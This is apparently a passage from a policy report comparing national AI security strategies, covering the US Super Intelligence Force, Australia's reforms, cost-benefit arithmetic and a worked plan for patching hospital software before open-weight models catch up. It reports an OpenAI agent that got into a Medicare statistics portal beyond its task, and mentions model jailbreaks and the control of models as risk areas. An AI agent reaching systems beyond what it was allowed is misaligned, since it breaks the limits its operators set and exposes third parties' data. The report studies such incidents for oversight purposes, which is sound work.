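The Action Plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, most of them meant to speed up AI development and build data centres faster. Its security measures include testing by CAISI, a centre for sharing information about threats, and DNA screening. The plan has no budget of its own.

In August 2026, the White House science office published a wider technology strategy listing 15 areas that the United States intends to lead, including AI, which has 12 subfields. According to Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, the list includes cryptocurrency technology but not open-weight AI. The omission proves little, since the science office describes its lists as incomplete and still has to publish a separate plan for AI. But the strategy came out only weeks after the open-weight model Kimi K3, and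 an official looking for the government's position on such models would not have found it there.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI, which his administration now calls super intelligence. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton, who is also Director of National Intelligence, is in charge, and the other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. Clayton's tasks include drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

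Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders can still use the powers of their own posts. For example, the trade commission's chair can investigate a company, but the force itself cannot make an agency spend money.

Members of the White House's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which gave them 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to do their work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that they asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the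 National Cyber Director will oversee the companies' September accord. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

The task force has committees for incident response, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, Asianet Newsable reports, so it brings together several of the offices that the argument for coordination is about. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord's latest milestones still rely largely on the companies. The companies agreed in December that a board committee at each would aim to review compliance by 31 January, CNA reports.

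A reporting system for AI companies could miss the misuse of open-weight models, because it covers what happens on the companies' own machines, and someone who misuses a downloaded model will not report it. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, put the security of open weights among his priorities for the White House AI task force, alongside industry self-regulation and talks with China (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

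If an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra arrives between January and April 2027, the force's recommendations may also come too late to prepare for it. The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to pursue foreign agents, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department says it will work with Clayton, but a company that discovers a break-in by foreign spies could now report it to either of two bodies with nearly the same name.

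### Australia's 18 recommendations

Australia learned about coordination from an accident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

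OpenAI noticed the breach in August. On 10 September it told the government by writing to a public inbox for reports of software flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defence agency, learned of the breach on 15 September (24 Ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

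The signals agency therefore learned of the breach about three months after it happened. A legal duty to report quickly would shorten only the last part of that delay, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. Shortening the delay from June to August would require better monitoring by the company, and better monitoring of the portal by the agency that ran it. The five-day delay in September was the government's own failure and the easiest to fix.

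On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It asked for the following, among other things:

- Ministers should consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves without causing a breach.
- Companies that report incidents and near misses should get some protection for doing so.
- Officials should examine options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by a model.
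- Government agencies should get clearer guidance on whom to alert.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations without the findings behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the recommended steps would have caught the breach sooner.

The government also announced a new regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, accept independent tests, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety rules and adapt when standards change. The government plans to put the legislation to Parliament next year but has not said when the duties will start or which models they will cover.

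In October, a parliamentary committee proposed going further by requiring companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). This would affect only companies that want to train there. The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, proposes evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers. Developers that train abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Sharing evaluators makes sense for a country that hosts none of the leading developers, though it would then depend on foreign institutes to report their findings promptly.

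Australia's measures concern companies that "wish to operate in Australia". A regulator can enforce them against OpenAI, which has customers there. It is much less clear what the regulator could do about a Chinese developer that publishes an open model on an American website. The incident made Australia good at thinking about closed models that misbehave, but its November announcements include little about the spread of open ones.

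### Governments compared

The table compares the strategies on five points that matter when the buffer is short. The fourth is whether a worrying test result automatically starts defensive work elsewhere in government, such as emergency patching.

| Strategy | Who leads | Money | Open weights | Test result starts defensive work? | What officials count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI Action Plan (2025) | White House offices, with jobs for many agencies | No budget of its own | Encouraged | No automatic link | No security targets |
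| US, critical-technology list (August 2026) | White House science office | None of its own | Absent | No | Nothing specific to AI security |
| US, Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Jay Clayton, for 120 days | None announced | No announced policy | Not so far | Companies' dates for auditors and board reviews |
| UK | Technology department, with AISI as tester | About £2 billion, of which £240 million for AISI | AISI measures their lag | No published rule | Actions completed, public computing power |
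| EU | European Commission with 27 member states | Target of €200 billion, mostly private | Partly exempt from the AI Act | Developers must reduce the risk; no automatic help for defenders | Investment, share of firms using AI |
| China | State Council and several ministries | State funds, one of them 60 billion yuan | Promoted, with export limits in draft | No published rule | How widely people and firms use AI |
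| Australia | Industry department, a new Office of AI and a planned regulator | A$29.9 million for its AI Safety Institute | Not in the November announcements | Not yet | Not yet settled |
| Singapore | A council chaired by the prime minister | Over S$1 billion in five years | The state funds its own open models | No published rule | Number of AI specialists |

The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they are a better guide to priorities than to effort. Nearly all the money goes to computing power, skills and adoption. Nobody seems to have published a rule under which a test result triggers emergency repairs, although some governments may have a secret one.

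Britain comes closest to having the parts of a national strategy. The government accepted all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote in 2025, but most of them concern growth. Britain also has AISI and the NCSC, which warned of a patch wave in May 2026, a few weeks after AISI reported on Mythos Preview. The warning rightly followed the report, but that depended on two agencies choosing to act, and the NCSC's advice does not fund any technicians.

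The EU places strong duties on AI developers, while its member states run hospitals and most cyber defence themselves. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND report (Giambertoni, 2026), compared four ways that AI might develop and found that shared testing and compatible standards between Europe and the United States would be beneficial in all of them. This would particularly help a European strategy, because a test in Washington could then alert 27 governments at once.

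China's State Council has set a 2027 target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents among people and firms. It also promotes open source, while the commerce ministry has drafted export controls, so China faces the same tension between growth and security as the United States. Beijing can settle such conflicts faster because one party controls every ministry, but outsiders learn little about how it does so.

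Singapore, a small state, can't delay an American or Chinese release, and its national programme, AI Singapore, built a recent version of its own language model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. But it can check who rents its data centres and who resells access to American models from its territory. Every ministry is also close to the prime minister, so roles are easier to settle than in Washington. A small state probably gains most from repairing its systems quickly and from agreements to hear about other countries' test results early.

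Australia could become the first country to combine these measures into one national strategy, since it is writing its rules now. The prime minister announced the Office of AI in July, according to Scimex. In an earlier response to a Senate report, the Australian Government described AI as something that "cuts across all sectors and government portfolios". It had consulted the defence, foreign and treasury departments, among others, though giving each department a deadline would be harder.

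### Whether governments carry out their strategies

The best evidence I know how to weigh here is a count of American legal requirements.

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined 45 AI requirements that two executive orders and one law had placed on federal agencies. They could verify fewer than 40% of these as met from public information. Nearly half of the agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true share could be higher.

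The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reached a similar view in 2024. It found that the Commission lacked the tools and information to coordinate member states' AI plans, had left its investment targets unchanged since 2018, and had no proper system for tracking results.

Britain's record looks better, but the evidence comes from the government itself, which reported in January 2026 that it had completed 38 of the 50 actions in its plan. Completing an action such as appointing an adviser is also easier than making a hospital safer.

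American officials have also met some short deadlines. The June order gave them 60 days to agree on a testing framework with AI developers, and they finished it by early August. The framework was a narrow task with named owners, and it needed no new law. Replacing the DNA rules, which took six times as long as planned, involved more offices and thousands of grant holders. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest giving each office a small task with a deadline.

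None of this research measured whether a strategy reduced harm. It shows only that governments often fail to do what they have announced, and that failure would be enough to waste a five-month buffer.

### Five months from warning to open model

Suppose that on 1 March a country's AI institute finds that a new closed model can take over the software that runs heating, door locks and medical equipment in hospitals and council buildings. The institute expects an open-weight model with the same ability around 1 August. The software runs in 2,000 organisations, 300 of which have no security staff. The numbers in this example are invented.

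| Month | Who acts | What they do | The plan is failing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | AI institute, strategy office, treasury | Repeat the test, alert named contacts within two days, release the reserve within two weeks | The cyber agency hears the news from a journalist, or the money needs a new cabinet decision |
| April | Developer, software makers, cyber agency | Give the software makers access to the model, write patches, list every organisation that runs the software | The list is incomplete on 30 April |
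| May | Software makers, visiting technicians, health ministry | Release the patches, start visiting the 300, set a deadline for everyone else | Technicians have finished fewer than 100 visits |
| June | Hospitals and councils, with their regulators | Install patches, cut off machines that nobody can patch, restore a system from backups | Most have not reported back, or the backups don't work |
| July | Cyber agency, strategy office, emergency services | Finish the visits, disconnect exposed machines, rehearse a week without computers | The list of unrepaired organisations is the same as in June |
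| August | AI institute, developer, outside reviewers | Test the open model on the day it appears, widen defenders' access, review the response | Nobody can say how many organisations remain exposed |

Each visit takes a team of two technicians about three days, so fifteen teams can complete 300 visits in the 60 working days from May to July. At $800 per technician per day, this costs about $1.4 million. If the treasury takes an extra month to release the money, the same teams have 40 working days and reach only 200 organisations. The country would then need 23 teams to complete all 300 visits, and it might not find that many technicians at short notice.

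The visits are not enough by themselves. If organisations patch as slowly as those in Verizon's study, the formula from the hospital example gives about 1,600 of the 2,000 still exposed on 1 August. Visiting the 300 lowers that to about 1,360. If the health ministry's deadline also gets 70% of the others to finish patching, instead of 26%, about 780 remain. The deadline achieves more than the visits, but the visits protect the organisations least able to help themselves. A rehearsal held long before March should test whether the ministry can enforce its deadline.

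The trade ministry can try to lengthen the five months by acting against resellers who help rivals copy the model, and the developer can hold back the dangerous function. The calendar includes no extra time from either measure. If an open model passes the institute's test in June, the cyber agency should skip ahead to disconnecting exposed machines. Disconnection can interrupt care, so the institute should first repeat its test on the open model itself.

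A false alarm would do the country little harm before July, because the software needed patching anyway. If no open equivalent has appeared by August, the visits can continue at a normal pace. Any emergency restriction should end on a date fixed in March unless ministers renew it.

If the capability were biological, the health ministry would fill the cyber agency's role, ordering masks in the first week and expanding sewage testing in the second month.

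### Judging a strategy

Counting completed actions is tempting because officials control the result. These measures are harder to flatter:

- *Days from a test result to a warning.* Count until the people who run the affected systems hear about it, and include the time the message spends in the wrong inbox.
- *Money that arrived.* Compare what the treasury promised with what hospitals and councils had received halfway through the buffer.
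- *Exposed organisations on the day an open equivalent appears.* This is the closest to the purpose of the plan.
- *Time to settle a dispute.* If the economics and security ministries disagree for two months about an open model, they have used up nearly half of a five-month buffer.
- *Results of unannounced exercises.* Someone should phone the duty officer on a Sunday and see what happens.

Egan and colleagues recommend regular reports to Congress, exercises with companies, and a review after each incident. An audit office should compile the figures, because a strategy's leaders will be reluctant to publish figures that make them look bad. It should publish totals and keep the names of exposed organisations secret.

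Good figures may not mean the plan is working, because attacks may be rare for other reasons. The cyber agency could check this cheaply through its visits. The 300 organisations can't all go first, so the agency could choose the order by lottery among those that are equally exposed. If the ones visited in May then suffer fewer break-ins over the summer than those still waiting, the visits probably helped. With only 300 organisations and few attacks, the comparison may be inconclusive, so the agency should also have testers try to break into a sample from each group.

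## Weighing security against growth, access and independence

A strategy can meet every deadline and still do more harm than it prevents. Rules against misuse may raise prices for small firms, expose private records or leave hospitals dependent on one foreign supplier. A government weighs these harms openly when it publishes, for each measure, what the country gives up, who bears the loss, and how much safety it expects to gain.

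### The AI trilemma

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), set out what he calls the AI trilemma in a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a CFR podcast about his argument, he explains that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public. These aims roughly correspond to national, economic and societal security, and Mallaby argues that no government can have as much as it wants of all three.

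In a strict trilemma, a government can achieve any two of three aims but never all three. In the textbook case from economics, a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and control of its own interest rates. Mallaby's trilemma is looser, since he claims only that the aims conflict "in certain respects", and it describes restrictions better than measures that build resilience. Chip export controls, for example, may preserve America's lead but reduce its chipmakers' sales. Repairing hospital software makes the country safer, reassures patients and doesn't restrict AI developers, so its main drawback is the expense.

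Mallaby also describes a conflict within national security. He thinks Washington concentrates on the danger of an AI-powered war between the United States and China and neglects the danger of criminals and terrorists getting the technology. He would loosen chip controls slightly if that persuaded China to join an agreement against proliferation. He suggests that a more equal balance might even be stabilising, because the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while no other country had them. That is a single case, and an agreement on AI would be harder to verify than one on uranium.

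Still, his proposal states both what the United States would give up and what it would want in return, which few official strategies do. But the United States should not concede much, because China may want part of this agreement anyway. Beijing's October draft would already ban exports of AI with strong hacking abilities.

### Resilience as an advantage

Brian Jackson's July 2026 paper for RAND is in effect a reply to Mallaby, although Jackson does not mention him. Jackson argues that a country should maximise AI's net benefit, meaning its benefits after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He notes that the American and Chinese plans both include measures against AI risk, but neither treats good risk management as a source of national advantage.

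Jackson imagines four futures in which AI brings large benefits and only the cost of incidents varies. In the first, incidents are small and rare. In the second, their cost is slightly less than the benefits, in the third it is slightly more, and in the fourth it is far more. He then compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a follower whose incidents cost 5% less. In both middle futures, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

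How long this takes depends heavily on the cost of incidents. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, incidents cost the leader c a year, and the follower starts one year later. If the follower's costs are lower by a share s, its total passes the leader's after t years, counted from the leader's start:

t = (100 − (1 − s)c) / (sc)

| Yearly cost of the leader's incidents | Follower's costs are 5% lower | Follower's costs are 20% lower |
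|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 years | 46 years |
| 50 | 21 years | 6 years |
| 80 | 6 years | 2.3 years |
| 95 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

Jackson's argument is therefore strong if incidents consume most of AI's benefits and weak if they consume a tenth. He accepts that resilience matters less in the milder futures, and says that incidents so far have been fairly cheap. For scale, he cites a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, unrelated to AI, that cost about $13 billion worldwide.

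His comparison also assumes that costs stay constant, but a leader would probably learn from its accidents. The follower may suffer before it gains anything, because criminals can attack it with other countries' models. Cheap open-weight models make such attacks more likely, and that risk is a better reason for a small country to invest in resilience than the hope of overtaking the United States.

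The futures are hypothetical, and Jackson deliberately leaves out who gains and who loses within each country. He notes that even in the best future, one group might enjoy the benefits while another bears the costs. A country's net benefit could therefore rise while all its councils were paying ransoms.

A simpler argument that security helps growth is that people avoid technology they don't trust. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, warned Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident could end America's lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untested models to market scares customers away. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the Federation of American Scientists cites polling in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and expects this distrust to slow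 useful adoption.

However, companies have not waited for trust before adopting AI. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately but only one in five had mature controls for them. Security probably helps growth more by preventing a disaster than by winning over cautious customers.

### What a measure has to achieve

Nobody can calculate the net benefit of a national strategy with much confidence. It is easier to do a break-even analysis, which calculates how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. If a measure costs C and lowers the chance of a loss L by d, it saves d × L on average, so it is worth its cost when d is at least C/L.

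In March 2026, RAND researchers used this method to ask whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This account comes from a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). The table shows the arithmetic for a $10 billion programme.

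| Loss the programme might prevent | Fall in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $13 billion, like the CrowdStrike failure | 77 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

Ten billion dollars is about three times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, which CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts at roughly $3.3 billion. How hard it is to cut the risk by one percentage point depends on the starting risk. If the chance of the trillion-dollar loss is 5%, the programme has to remove a fifth of that risk. If the chance is 0.5%, even a perfect programme could not break even on that loss alone. The timing of the loss also matters. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a trillion-dollar loss ten years away is worth $744 billion today, which raises the required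 cut to 1.3 percentage points.

The method shows what a programme must achieve, but not whether it can. Nobody can measure a one-point change in the probability of something that has never happened. Smaller measures are easier to judge. In the invented plan to send technicians to 300 hospitals and councils, each visit cost $4,800. If a successful attack on one of them costs $1 million, a visit must lower the chance of an attack succeeding there by about half a percentage point to cover its cost. Officials could look for that effect because a lottery would set the order of visits. The research programme might still be the better investment, because its findings could protect every user of AI, but its supporters should admit how much they are guessing.

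Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums by counting the value of lives saved. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. In most of the cases it models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that a government need not believe catastrophe is 90% likely before it acts.

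His estimate concerns the chance that AI kills people on a vast scale, so it has little bearing on a ransomware attack on a town council. It also depends on the spending being effective, and the world has few AI safety programmes with proven results that could use $300 billion. The estimate is more useful for rejecting the claim that a small risk deserves no money than for setting a budget.

Break-even analysis leaves out several other things:

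- *Side effects.* Better disease monitoring also helps with ordinary flu, so its benefits start before any attack. A restriction that slows growth has a cost that never appears in the budget. If it cut American GDP by 0.1%, it would cost about $30 billion a year and would have to lower the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss by three percentage points.
- *Other uses of the money.* Several programmes may pass the test when the government can afford only one.
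- *Values without a price.* Privacy and independence count for nothing unless someone puts a figure on them.
- *Politics.* A measure that would pay for itself may never become law. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that 24 American experts considered 11 kinds of measure in early 2025. They had little optimism about the feasibility or desirability of most of them, and became more sceptical over three rounds. They gave these answers more than a year before Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, so they might answer differently now.

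### Cheap models and their misuse

The economic case for cheap AI depends on its use throughout the economy. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Jeffrey Ding compares AI competition to a marathon of adoption, while others see a sprint to build the most powerful model. Mallaby largely agrees. On a visit to China in March 2026, he learned that cameras and robots use AI to inspect and repair the bullet trains between Shanghai and Beijing, which mechanics used to do by crawling underneath.

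Low prices matter most to small users. A firm that uses a model to answer a million customer emails a year might put in 2,000 tokens and get out 500 for each one. At late-2026 prices, it would pay $600 a year for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or $9,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. If a ban on Chinese open-weight models forced 100,000 such firms to switch from DeepSeek to GPT-6.2 Sol, they would pay $840 million more a year in total, or less if some found a cheaper replacement.

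To justify that cost, the ban would have to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.84 percentage points. It would probably achieve almost none of that reduction, because criminals would keep using the models. Testing 20 of the most capable open models a year, at an assumed $1 million each, would cost $20 million, which a reduction of only 0.02 points would justify. The tests are probably worth the money if they keep dangerous abilities out of even one important model.

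Growth policy can also add to the danger when firms don't pay for the harm they cause. A company that deploys an AI agent carelessly keeps the savings, while its customers and suppliers may bear some of the damage. Jackson borrows the term "security externality" for this and suggests clear rules on liability and insurance, with government help for very large losses. Insurers could then charge careless firms more, without restrictions on the models. Liability and insurance work poorly against anonymous criminals, but they would make a business more careful about giving an agent access to its payment system.

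### User checks, privacy and small firms

Checking who uses a dangerous capability restricts access less than banning it, but it creates a record. Anthropic asks individual security researchers for photo identification and keeps records of what approved users do. A foreign intelligence service would value a list of the people who test a country's power grid and the weaknesses they found. Companies that hold such records should therefore protect them as carefully as they protect model weights.

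A narrower check does less damage to privacy. Users prove their identity only when they ask for working attacks, and can stay anonymous for requests such as help with a spreadsheet. An outside verifier could inspect the documents and tell the AI company only that the person qualifies, so the company never holds a passport scan. Investigators would then have to ask two organisations for evidence after a misuse, which might delay them by a day.

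Jackson's proposal for a public hotline on AI misbehaviour would collect much less information about ordinary users. He models it on See Something, Say Something, the American campaign that asked people to report possible terrorist activity, and concedes that those reports had limited accuracy. A hotline would also pick up only incidents that people notice, such as a strange order from a supplier's agent, and would miss a quiet theft of records.

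The same check costs small firms more per employee. If an application takes 40 hours of work at $60 an hour, it costs $2,400, which is $480 per employee in a firm of five and 48 cents in a firm of 5,000. A firm that applies separately to three AI companies pays three times. A government could let one approval count with every provider, but this would put all the applicants' details in one place. It could also pay the cost for small applicants, which would come to $24 million for 10,000 firms at $2,400 each.

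### Restricted release and market power

The US government already depends on companies for most of its knowledge of frontier AI. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the government's non-defence spending on AI research in fiscal year 2025. OpenAI researchers thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

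Restricting the most dangerous functions to a few companies and their chosen customers gives those companies more power. Security firms without access to Mythos Preview had to compete against firms that had it. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes a different trilemma in response. It argues that the American strategy ties the state to a few firms that answer to shareholders, while China avoids the conflict between state and company by abolishing the distinction between them.

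Concentration also has a security benefit, since a government can inspect three developers far more thoroughly than thirty. The companies' own interest in security depends partly on how they earn money, which CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) treats as important for national security. A company that sells access to a closed model gains when governments restrict open ones, whereas a chipmaker gains when everyone runs their own models. Ministers should expect safety advice from either to support policies that increase its sales.

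Uneven enforcement makes the problem worse. Mallaby points out that the June order required Anthropic to withdraw its model but didn't apply to OpenAI, which also had a powerful hacking model. He wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release, as regulators do with drugs. Equal treatment would remove one source of unfair advantage, but compulsory tests could create another if only rich companies can afford them. Setting a high threshold for testing and funding the tests publicly would reduce that risk.

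A government can also make equal treatment a condition of restricted release. The developer would have to accept any applicant who meets published criteria, at a published price, and the restriction would end once an open model had the same ability. A developer that wants discretion to refuse suspicious applicants could keep it if an outside body reviewed the refusals.

### The cost of independence

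In June 2026 a decision in Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from its newest models. Social Europe notes that Europe has the world's most ambitious AI rules but neither designs nor controls the technology it depends on.

Mallaby calls complete independence a pipe dream, since even the United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. He would advise European leaders to strengthen the parts of the supply chain that others need, so that Europe could bargain for access to AI models. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and 99% of smartphones contain chips based on designs from Britain's Arm.

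Such leverage may deter a long embargo, but it does little for a hospital whose software suddenly stops working. Europe would also hurt itself by withholding ASML's machines, because they make the chips that run the models it wants. A government needs fallback systems that keep working during negotiations.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with two foreign providers | One company failing or cutting off a customer | Their government may order both to stop |
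| A tested open-weight model on domestic servers | A foreign cut-off | The model ages, and may contain hidden flaws |
| An open model adapted to local language and data | The same, and poor service in small languages | It also needs skilled staff |
| A frontier model trained at home | Dependence on foreign models | The chips are still foreign, and the model soon falls behind |

The second arrangement looks like the best value for most countries. Twenty servers with eight chips each would cost $10 million, assuming $500,000 per server. That is a tenth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and a country training its own model would have to spend again every year to keep up. Singapore chose the third arrangement when it built its language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

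Independence can weaken security if a government insists on domestic models for everything. Kimi K3, for instance, never took full control of a browser in tests where the leading American models often did. A defender who had to use a weaker model might miss flaws that attackers could find with a better one. A sensible rule would be to use the best available model to look for flaws and a locally held one to keep essential services running.

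Some services should also be able to run without AI. Jackson recommends that power companies and emergency services keep manual methods they can return to, and warns that these cost money to maintain. The advice also applies to countries with their own models, since a domestic model can fail too.

### Jobs, public services and equal access

Most strategies promise to help workers adjust to AI. Jackson treats this as part of security, because large job losses could cause unrest that wipes out some of AI's benefits. His evidence is shots fired at an Indianapolis politician's home, apparently over a data centre, and two violent incidents at or near the home of OpenAI's chief executive. None of these incidents shows that job losses lead to violence. Helping displaced workers is strongly justified even without the security argument.

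Measures against hacking and biological weapons have little direct effect on employment. A filter that blocks malicious software doesn't stop a company from replacing its clerks, and the plan for visiting 300 organisations needed only 30 technicians. Security measures and retraining mainly compete for money. If retraining costs $10,000 a person, the $10 billion for the research programme would retrain a million people. A government that promises both should say where the money for each will come from.

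Public services benefit from AI but are badly exposed when it fails. A benefits office might need 100 clerks without AI and 40 with it. If it keeps ten more and has them practise regularly, it gives up a sixth of the savings but can still pay urgent claims by hand during an attack or breakdown. If the economics ministry has already counted all 60 posts as savings, the security ministry will have nobody to run the manual system. The two ministries should agree on how many clerks to keep before the office signs a contract.

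Identity checks and high prices are the biggest obstacles to equal access. A self-taught researcher without accreditation may be denied access that an employee of a large bank gets in days, and a school may be unable to pay for a closed model. Open models help both, but the school may have no technician to protect it from attackers who use them. Paying for a technician improves both equality and security.

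How a government provides security also affects equality. People who chose the cheapest models because they had little money lose the most if the government bans those models. If it instead pays for repairs, tests and technicians out of general taxation, people with higher incomes contribute more, and the cost appears in a budget that the legislature has to approve.
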